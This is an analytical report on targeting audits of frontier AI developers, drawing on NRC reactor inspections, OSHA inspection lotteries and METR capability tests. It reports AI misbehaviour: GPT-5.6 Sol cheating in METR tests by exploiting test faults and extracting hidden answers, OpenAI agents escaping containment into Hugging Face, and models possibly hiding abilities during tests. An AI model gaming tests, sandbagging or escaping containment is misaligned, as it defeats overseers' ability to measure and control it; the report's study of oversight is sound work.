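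How much this matters depends on what the numbers are for. Jackson and colleagues argue that setting a safety threshold may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, but that rough or directional ones may be enough for setting priorities. Two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the possible responses in the same order. In the invented example, a claim that the audit leaves only $4.3 million of expected loss undetected would deserve little trust because it depends on every number being right. The split of hours is more reliable because an error that affects every area equally cancels out.

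Unfortunately, the errors probably aren't equal. Jackson and colleagues note that even in cybersecurity, risk models cover only some scenarios, and that loss of control is even harder to cover. This suggests that auditors could underestimate containment risk more than misuse risk, which is the worse error in the example. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. They may therefore now overestimate containment risk because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Murray and colleagues add that if AI models hide their abilities during tests, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others.

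When experts disagree, a team can average their estimates or average the plans based on them. If one expert puts containment at 10 and another at 40, the average estimate is 25, which gives the area 255 hours. Averaging the two plans gives it 240 hours. Hong shows that the averaged plan sometimes has the better true chance of finding the target, even though its calculated chance is always slightly lower.

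The team can also postpone the choice. As the value of containment goes from 10 to 40, misuse safeguards get between 258 and 304 hours, containment between 194 and 286, and release governance between 56 and 102. The lowest figures for the three areas add up to 508 hours, which the team should spend the same way whichever expert is right. It can start with those and assign the other 92 after testing a checkpoint from the new training run.

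## How the United States inspects nuclear reactors after warning signs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, inspects them using a combination of fixed schedules, risk rankings and event triggers. It introduced this system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000. Critics had found its earlier method inconsistent, highly subjective and hard to follow, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

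### The minimum every plant receives

The NRC divides safety into seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. Three concern the reactor itself: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping emergency systems ready, and maintaining the barriers that hold radioactive material in. The others are emergency planning, radiation exposure of workers, radiation exposure of the public, and physical security.

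Every plant receives baseline inspections in all seven areas, however well it has performed. Risk determines how often and how deeply inspectors look at each subject. Fire protection gets a lot of attention, for example, because the plants' risk models show that internal fires contribute significantly to the chance of core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to fail. At the start of 2025, baseline inspections took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. At least two resident inspectors also work at each plant, where they can notice small changes and respond quickly to events.

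With this guaranteed minimum, a low risk estimate can't leave an area uninspected, as it could in the 600-hour example.

Between inspections, the NRC tracks performance indicators, figures that the companies report. One is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, and more than three in 7,000 hours of operation takes a plant out of the normal range. Indicators cost little to collect and leave little room for judgement, but they cover only what someone chose to count.

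### How a bad result leads to more inspection

When inspectors find a more than minor fault in a company's performance, the NRC grades it by colour. For faults that affect the reactor, the colour usually depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, White up to 1 in 100,000, Yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and Red anything higher. Indicators use the same four colours, with their own limits.

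The grade depends on what could have happened as well as what did. At one plant, operators lost the system that cools the reactor during a shutdown but restored it well before the water could boil. The NRC acknowledged that the event had no actual safety consequence, yet its preliminary grade was worse than Green. The cooling had failed early in the shutdown, when no automatic system was available to inject water and the main containment was not working.

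The NRC uses an action matrix to decide how to respond to these colours. A plant with only Green results stays in the first column and gets the baseline inspections. One or two White results generally lead to a follow-up inspection of the cause, and a Yellow result or several Whites in one cornerstone lead to a broader one. A Red result or repeated serious problems can lead to a large inspection of the whole organisation. The last column is for plants that the NRC won't allow to operate.

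In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that a White finding the company identified itself would still get a follow-up inspection but would no longer count in the matrix (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). This gives companies a reason to look for and report their own faults, but a company could now find several significant faults in its own plant without the matrix showing a wider problem.

### Choosing a response to an incident

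Grading a finding can take months, so the NRC has a separate procedure, Management Directive 8.3 (NRC, 2023), for deciding what to do straight after an incident. The directive covers events that pose an actual or potential hazard, including faults that inspectors discover before anything has gone wrong.

The NRC has three kinds of extra inspection. One or more specialists, mostly from the NRC's regional office, carry out a special inspection. An augmented inspection team does similar work for more serious events, often with experts from elsewhere. An incident investigation team is the most independent. A senior manager leads it, and it reports directly to the agency's top staff official. As far as possible, its members should have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant, because the directive also calls for examining whether the NRC's own oversight contributed to the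 event.

The choice begins with deterministic criteria, yes-or-no questions that need no probabilities. Did the plant operate outside the conditions it was designed for? Was there a significant loss of integrity in the fuel, the cooling system or the containment? Did a safety function fail, or did equipment fail repeatedly? Could other plants have the same defect? A reactor shutdown without complications normally doesn't need an evaluation.

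If the answer to any of these questions is yes, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what happened and which equipment was working or out of service for maintenance. The estimate puts the event in one of five bands.

| Conditional probability of core damage | Responses to consider |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection |
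| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented team |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented team or incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team |

The bands overlap on purpose, because the first estimate rests on incomplete information. Managers can choose the stronger response if the estimate is very uncertain or the answers to the yes-or-no questions are worrying. Under the NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), the head of the regional office can order a special inspection alone, but has to involve headquarters once the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. The top staff official decides whether to send an incident investigation team. Staff should generally file the decision and the reasons for it within seven days of the event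 or discovery, even if they decide to do nothing.

Some events can trigger an inspection without a risk calculation, because the risk models don't cover them well. An intruder inside the protected area is enough for managers to consider a full investigation, and a lost or stolen weapon is enough for a special inspection. The same applies to unusually complex or poorly understood circumstances.

### Davis-Besse, from discovery to result

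Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, shut down to refuel in February 2002. Workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle moved. They cleared the deposits around it and found a large hole in the lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, not designed for the purpose, still held back the pressurised water.

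The operator, FirstEnergy, notified the NRC in early March, and the agency sent an augmented inspection team within about a week. It also made sure the reactor couldn't restart without its agreement. In May the team reported that the company had missed several chances to find the corrosion earlier. The NRC graded the failure Red in 2003, more than a year after the discovery, and allowed the plant to restart in March 2004.

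Under the current criteria, the corrosion would qualify for a risk estimate, because the cooling system had lost its integrity and other plants had similar nozzles. In 2004 NRC analysts estimated that the corrosion and other faults at the plant had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year. That is in the top band, where the prescribed response is an incident investigation team rather than the augmented team that the agency sent. But the analysts had two years to produce that figure, while the managers had only a few days to choose a team. In an incident like this one, the yes-or-no criteria are probably more useful than the risk estimate.

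The response after the discovery was fast, but earlier monitoring had missed the problem. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant. Its performance indicators were green, but none of them measured the condition of the lid. Unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen but stayed well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute.

Boric acid also kept clogging the air coolers inside the containment building, and rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors. During the refuelling in 2000, workers saw rust-stained deposits on the lid. NRC inspectors knew about several of these problems but didn't connect them. The company had blamed the deposits on leaks from joints above the lid, so each sign looked like a minor maintenance problem.

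The NRC had identified the right risk. In 2001, after cracks appeared in similar nozzles at another plant, it asked operators about theirs, and its staff drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The agency then let the plant run until mid-February 2002, relying partly on information from FirstEnergy about earlier inspections. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC. The cracks at the other plant had triggered scrutiny of Davis-Besse, but the NRC judged how urgent the problem was partly from evidence that the company supplied.

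Neither the Reactor Oversight Process nor the system it replaced caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The case isn't an entirely fair test of the new process, which was less than two years old at the time, while the corrosion had probably been developing for longer. Afterwards the NRC ordered closer examinations of reactor lids, added checks for boric acid corrosion to its routine inspections, and told inspectors to look harder at problems that companies had left unresolved. In 2006 it also gave more weight in its assessments to safety culture, such as whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

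### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

In February 2026, NRC staff proposed the largest change to the system since it began. Congress had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and President Trump had directed it by executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
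| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Indicators, problem identification and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

The NRC staff's main argument is that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and sudden shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the system's first five years. These are better evidence than a fall in inspection findings, because findings also fall when inspectors do less checking. The number of Green findings was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections. The staff admit that they can't calculate exactly how many inspection hours the improvement justifies cutting. Past inspections may also have contributed to the improvement.

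The commissioners approved the plan with changes in March, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how well companies find and correct their own problems, which the staff had wanted to merge into other work. Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes* explains that this inspection will take place every three years, with a team of two instead of four. The commissioners also cut engineering inspections further than the staff had asked. These took an average of 280 hours a year. The staff proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners made it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year.

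Some of the cuts affect the kind of evidence that inspectors missed at Davis-Besse. The staff recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. Under the new rules, inspectors generally report a fault only if it had an actual impact, and one that only reduces a safety margin counts as minor. Companies must still correct minor faults, but several small signs of the same problem may be harder to connect if they never appear in a report. The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden faults and being slower to notice early signs of declining safety.

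Critics also worry about the agency's independence. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where she said self-inspections had overlooked safety problems. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant safety issues that the plants had missed.

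The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) emphasises that two resident inspectors will remain at each plant. The staff expect regional offices to have fewer people available, so residents will take over some of the specialists' work and help with inspections after incidents. Seven resident offices were already below 90% staffed in 2025, according to the NRC. Event-triggered inspection depends on having inspectors free when an event happens, but this spare capacity is easy to cut because it looks idle in a year with few events.

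The NRC plans to review the effects by December 2028 and can restore inspection hours if safety declines significantly. That could be too late at a plant where corrosion develops for years without affecting any indicator.

### What auditors of AI developers could borrow

A guaranteed minimum of inspection would transfer well to frontier AI developers. Auditors could inspect every major area of a developer each year, even if only briefly, and use the remaining time for the largest risks. The scale would be hard to match, because even the reduced reactor baseline is about twice the 600 hours in the earlier example, and the NRC does that much inspection at each site every year.

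Graded responses would also work in AI audits. If an AI agent escapes its test environment but reaches only another computer inside the company, one or two evaluators who already know the systems could investigate. If it breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the auditors could send a larger team with outside specialists. If nobody understands how the agent escaped, or if the auditors had previously approved the containment, the investigators should have had no part in the earlier audit.

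Auditors and developers could agree on criteria like these in advance, along with who decides and how quickly. They should also record decisions not to investigate, so that someone can later check whether the threshold was too high.

The NRC's probability bands wouldn't work for AI developers. Reactor analysts can estimate the chance of core damage because plants change slowly, engineers know which combinations of failures lead to it, and they have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. The average American plant is about 42 years old, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. AI also has no single outcome that corresponds to core damage. Each NRC band covers a factor of ten, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, as estimates of AI risk could easily be, could move an incident from no extra inspection to the range for a full investigation. For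 now, AI auditors would do better to copy the yes-or-no criteria that the NRC uses for intruders and other events its models don't cover.

The NRC can also keep a reactor shut until it is satisfied, whereas most AI auditors depend on the developer's cooperation. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compared nine auditing systems in fields including aviation, finance, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, safety claims were hard to verify, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

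They recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, security and tests through a model's ordinary interface. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. The comparison only moderately supports the recommendation, because it describes who audits each industry and doesn't measure whether the audits work.

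## What workplace safety inspections show about targeting

The NRC inspects every reactor, so nobody can compare inspected plants with similar uninspected ones. Workplace safety agencies visit only a small share of sites and have chosen some of them by lottery. Economists have used these lotteries to measure the effects of inspections and where those effects are largest.

### A lottery in California

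From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some sites in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected sites fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

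The lottery solves a problem that affects any event-triggered audit. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that a site's injury rate usually falls soon after a sharp rise, whether or not anyone inspects it. If the rise triggers an inspection, the inspection will seem to have caused the fall. Likewise, if an AI developer is audited after an incident and then goes a few months without another, that is weak evidence that the audit worked.

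Levine and colleagues also used workers' compensation claims to measure injuries, rather than the injury logs that firms keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and make firms improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the site gets safer. Auditors of AI developers should expect the same effect, because a company that improves its monitoring after an audit will probably report more incidents.

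A Department of Labor review rated the California study's causal evidence "moderate" because the researchers didn't know which firms had lost the lottery and had to build a comparison group by matching industry, region and size. The study covered only single-site firms in one state. It also didn't cover inspections that follow accidents or complaints, which Levine put at about half of all US workplace safety inspections, so it doesn't directly test event triggers.

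### The federal rule and three alternatives

From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces each year and listed for inspection the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates of injuries that kept people off work or changed their duties. The rates were two years old by the time inspectors used them. If a local office couldn't visit every site on its list, software chose a random subset.

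Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, analysed 16,141 list entries from this programme, and this time they knew which sites had not been randomly selected for inspection. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

That figure is uncertain. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis planned in advance found a 4% fall in injuries, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That analysis did not adjust for the 24% of unchosen sites that inspectors visited within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. The higher estimate tries to correct for those visits. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the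 estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the method.

The team then asked what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections at different sites. They randomly split the lottery sample in half and trained two models on one half. The first predicted how many serious injuries a site would have without an inspection, using characteristics such as its industry, size, location and past injuries. The second, called a causal forest, compared inspected and uninspected sites with similar characteristics to estimate how much an inspection would reduce injuries at each site.

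Next, they used both models to rank the sites in the other half, which the models had not seen. Among the top-ranked sites, they compared those the lottery had chosen with those it had not. They repeated the whole procedure with 250 different splits. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

| How the agency chooses sites | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's rule |
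|---|---|
| OSHA's rule: high injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery | 1.0 |
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that using machine learning to target inspections could have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade they studied.

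Most of the improvement came from the simplest change. Conversable Economist attributes this gain to using four years of injury data instead of one, because a single bad year may be due to bad luck, and the firm may have already fixed the problem. Another likely reason is that OSHA ranked sites by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries. Ranking by number favours large sites, where the same percentage improvement prevents more injuries.

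For an AI auditor, too, several years of smaller failures in one area may be a better guide than last year's most publicised incident, unless the developer's systems have changed so much that the old failures are irrelevant.

### Highest risk or largest effect

The last two rows of the table differ in principle. Suppose an agency can inspect only one of two sites. Without an inspection, a foundry will have 40 serious injuries over the next five years and a warehouse will have 20. Inspecting the foundry would prevent 5% of its injuries, or 2, because the managers already know about the hazards and new furnaces will take years to install. Inspecting the warehouse would prevent 25%, or 5, because nobody has noticed that its machines lack guards. An agency that targets the highest risk would inspect the foundry, while one that targets the largest reduction in injuries would inspect the warehouse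 and prevent three more.

If an inspection cut injuries by 10% at both sites, it would prevent 4 at the foundry and 2 at the warehouse, so both rules would choose the foundry. OSHA may have faced roughly this situation, since the two rules performed almost equally well. In a check on the 2007–2010 lists, Johnson and colleagues found that being chosen for inspection reduced yearly injuries by 0.8 to 1.0 at the sites with the most predicted injuries, depending on the data used to train the model. The reduction was 0.6 to 0.7 at the sites with the largest estimated effects. The margins of error are too wide to tell which rule is better.

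Predicted risk is also easier to check than the estimated effect of an inspection. If inspectors leave a site alone, they can later compare its injuries with the prediction. But nobody can observe the same site both with and without an inspection over the same period, so researchers can check estimated effects only as averages across groups of sites, and only if something like a lottery decides which sites are inspected.

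The effect of an audit depends on whether the developer acts on the findings. The formula that divided 600 hours between three areas assumed that the developer repaired every defect. Multiplying each area's value by the chance of repair would be more realistic, but a developer that ignored its last audit would then get less attention in the next one. An auditor could avoid rewarding inaction by also counting a finding's value to customers, regulators and the public, who can act on it even if the developer doesn't.

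### Why some inspections should stay random

Any ranking depends on what the agency already knows. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing sites by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards haven't yet seriously hurt anyone. OSHA partly addressed these problems by checking a random sample of survey answers against firms' own logs. Each year it also added some sites to the inspection list because they hadn't answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates.

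Random checks also give an unbiased estimate of how common a problem is. Suppose a developer's agents produce a million transcripts (records of what the agents wrote and did) a month. Monitoring software flags 2,000 of them, and the auditors have time to read 1,000. If they read only flagged transcripts and 15% show a real violation, they find 150 violations but learn nothing about the 998,000 unflagged transcripts.

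If they instead read 700 flagged transcripts and 300 drawn at random from the rest, they find about 105 violations among the flagged ones. If 3 of the 300 random transcripts (1%) also show violations, that suggests the software misses about 10,000 violations a month, with a plausible range of about 2,000 to 29,000. The auditors find about 45 fewer violations among flagged transcripts, but they learn that the software misses far more than it catches.

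The third reason is that firms react to what inspectors do. Economists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses where to look, a firm chooses where to break the rules, and each tries to anticipate the other. Suppose a firm could save $1 million by cutting corners in either of two areas but would lose $10 million if caught. If the inspector always checks the first area, the firm can safely cut corners in the second. If the inspector checks the first area 80% of the time and the second 20%, the firm expects to lose at least $2 million by cutting corners in either one, which is more than it would save.

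The threat of inspection works only if the firm notices it. Johnson and colleagues compared sites just above and just below OSHA's cutoffs. Sites just above a cutoff were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected, yet among uninspected sites, those above the cutoff had no fewer later injuries than those below it. Firms also didn't appear to alter their reports to stay below the cutoff.

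Firms on OSHA's inspection list had little chance to react. They didn't know they were on it until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed every year and applied to rates from two years earlier. By contrast, an AI developer that has agreed its audit triggers in advance knows the exact thresholds. If a certain test score triggers an audit, a developer can stop testing just below it, so auditors should also examine a random selection of the runs that don't reach the trigger.

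### Targeting firms by their record

If penalties are small, random inspection may not deter anyone. *Regulatory dealing* notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and that the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply much of the time. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out that models based only on a firm's current behaviour do not easily explain this. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) proposes an explanation based on the firm's record.

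In Harrington's model, the agency sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in good standing and treats them leniently. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a watch list, where inspections are more frequent and penalties are higher. It can return to good standing after an inspector finds it complying.

Suppose that compliance costs a firm $10,000 a month and the largest possible fine is $15,000. Firms in good standing have a 20% chance of inspection each month, and a first violation moves them to a watch list without a fine. On the watch list, the monthly chance of inspection is 50% and every violation found brings the full fine. A firm that always breaks the rules eventually stays on the watch list and pays an average of $7,500 a month. A firm that breaks them in good standing but complies on the watch list spends an average of five months in good standing, then two on the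 list, at an average cost of about $2,900 a month. The firm therefore chooses the second approach and complies, on average, two months in seven.

Under this system, the agency averages two inspections every seven months. If it spread them evenly, the expected fine would be about $4,300 a month, and the firm would never comply. The agency could get the same compliance with half the inspections by moving firms onto the watch list at random, without inspecting those in good standing.

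Other explanations of the puzzle are possible. *Regulatory dealing* suggests that the agency may tolerate violations in some places in return for better compliance in others. Some evidence also weighs against leaving firms with good records alone. In a study of water pollution under the US Clean Water Act, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators. This was because the agency seldom had to carry out its threat against these firms, so the threat took few resources to maintain, and not because the firms were more responsive to it.

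Auditors could apply Harrington's idea to a single developer's safeguards. They might test a filter monthly after it fails an audit, and return to yearly tests once it has passed several times. This would work only if the developer found the extra tests costly or embarrassing, since private auditors can't impose fines.

However, the firm in the example still breaks the rules in five months out of seven. This may be a good result for minor pollution, but not for a safeguard against biological weapons. A good record also counts for less after a new training run.

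### From thousands of workplaces to a few developers

OSHA's data were unusually good for targeting. Uninspected sites in the lottery averaged about 4.6 serious injuries a year, and the prediction model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between sites. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and there have been no catastrophes, so nobody can fit a similar model or measure whether audits make a catastrophe less likely.

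Auditors can still sample smaller units inside each developer. There are enough transcripts for the statistical methods above. Safeguards are fewer, but auditors could rank them by risk, check the riskiest, and add one or two picked at random from the bottom of the list.

The effect of audits on training runs would be harder to measure than the effect of workplace inspections. Suppose a developer has 20 runs in a year and lets auditors examine 10 of them, chosen at random. Suppose also that half of all runs would later produce a serious rule violation without an audit, but only a quarter would with one. A standard statistical test would detect even an effect that large less than one time in ten. Random selection would still be worthwhile because any run could be audited, but auditors would have to pool results from several developers or years to learn whether their work helped.

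Random sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. If one transcript in a million shows an agent preparing a serious attack, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.03% chance of including it. Auditors have to look for such cases where they expect them, for example in runs where agents had unusually broad permissions.

OSHA used software to choose sites, and its inspectors arrived unannounced. AI auditors would need similar control over which transcripts they read. If the developer chooses the transcripts, or knows in advance which ones the auditors will read, the sample is no longer random in any useful sense. The auditors should select the transcripts themselves, after the agents have finished and the logs can't be changed. They also need to check the developer's list of training runs against its computing records, because a run missing from the list can't be selected.

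## GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of capability tests as triggers

Triggering audits with a capability test ties them closely to danger, because a training run matters mostly for what the model can do afterwards. But the trigger works only if someone runs the test often enough and the score is reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the same test runs produced three different scores, and the highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

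### A threshold, a margin and a date for the next test

A model that scores just below a capability threshold may cross it before the next test, so the audit should be triggered at a lower score to leave a safety margin. The developer and its auditors also have to agree on when the next test is due.

Testing at fixed times is simple, but a developer might finish a large training run the week after a test. Testing after a set rise in computing power covers large runs, but it can miss gains from changes that need little extra computing power, such as better tools.

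Under its early rule, Anthropic retested its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after three months of improvements made since the initial training. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power, so three times the computing power with a method three times as efficient is a ninefold rise. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its staff would be warned while a dangerous ability was still a sixfold rise in effective compute away. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold retesting interval, a model that passed one test should have reached the next without gaining that ability.

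The rule was hard to comply with. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. It completed one round of tests three days late, and in one area it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had made teams concentrate on frequent tests instead of better ones. That complaint is reasonable, but a longer interval needs a wider buffer, and Anthropic no longer set a fixed one.

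The version in effect since July 2026 has no fixed multiple of compute. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Anthropic decides what is significant, and the 30 days start only when it has decided. An outside auditor would need to see the underlying test results to know whether the company had decided late.

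### How much a capability can grow between tests

If a measured capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between tests T months apart, so the safety margin must be at least that factor.

One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates show faster growth. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts it at four months.

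The last column below shows the score at which an audit should start if the threshold is a 40-hour horizon, a figure invented for this example, and the horizon doubles every four months.

| Months between tests | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 3 months | Score that should start an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times | 24 hours |
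| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 14 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times | 5 hours |

The margin also has to cover the time the test and audit take. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues recommend take six to eight weeks. If these add two months to a six-month interval, the horizon can grow fourfold before the auditors finish, so the audit should start at a horizon of 10 hours instead of 14.

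Growth is also uneven. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. With a four-month doubling time, the formula predicts that the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 over that period, but the measured horizon grew by a factor of 2.4. Some of the difference may be measurement error, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

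The doubling time may be getting shorter. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a doubled pace cut the doubling time from four months to two, six months would bring eightfold growth, and a margin of 2.8 would be far too small. Basing the margin on the fastest plausible growth is therefore safer than using the average.

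### Three scores from the same test runs

To measure a time horizon, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors have done most of the tasks first, which gives each task a length in human time. The model attempts each one six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

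where p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model can work alone. The contractors also know little about each project beforehand, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

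GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in tests by METR (2026), which defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some attempts, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests used to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it believes the wording of instructions can also affect the rate.

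The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have been able to solve some of these tasks honestly |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several of the most informative long tasks have no results left |
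| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Finding a fault in the test counts as doing the task |

METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a result of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this was close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

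The estimated horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If other tasks of that length gave the same results, the estimated horizon would be below 16 hours under the first two rules and above 16 hours under the third.

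METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. The strict score depends on how the model behaved as well as what it can do, and the other two are in a range where METR has too few tasks to measure well. An auditor with a 40-hour threshold would conclude from the strict score that the model was safely below it, and from the other two that the model had already crossed it. The trigger therefore has to specify the scoring rule, and the auditors should choose that rule before they see the results.

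A cautious trigger could use the top of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. With the strict score, the top is 3.5 times the estimate. Covering fourfold growth as well would take a margin of about 14 (3.5 × 4), so a 40-hour threshold would require an audit once a model's estimated horizon reached just under 3 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). With this margin, practically every new leading model would trigger an audit, and the test would no longer help auditors decide which ones needed it.

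To reach a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research. It therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement is sensible, but it rests on weaker evidence than a direct measurement. The scores came from the developer being assessed, and relying on the trend means assuming that the new model follows it, when a trigger should detect models that don't.

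OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Why the test ran out of difficult tasks

A test is saturated when models solve so much of it that it can no longer measure how capable they are. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

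METR had tried to prevent this. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even with 31 tasks, the margin of error on a model's success rate could be as large as 18 percentage points either way if the model completed half of them. Running each task six times reduces this margin less than one might expect, because many tasks turn out the same way every time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. Cotra adds that METR has more often had to guess how long people would need for the long tasks instead of timing them.

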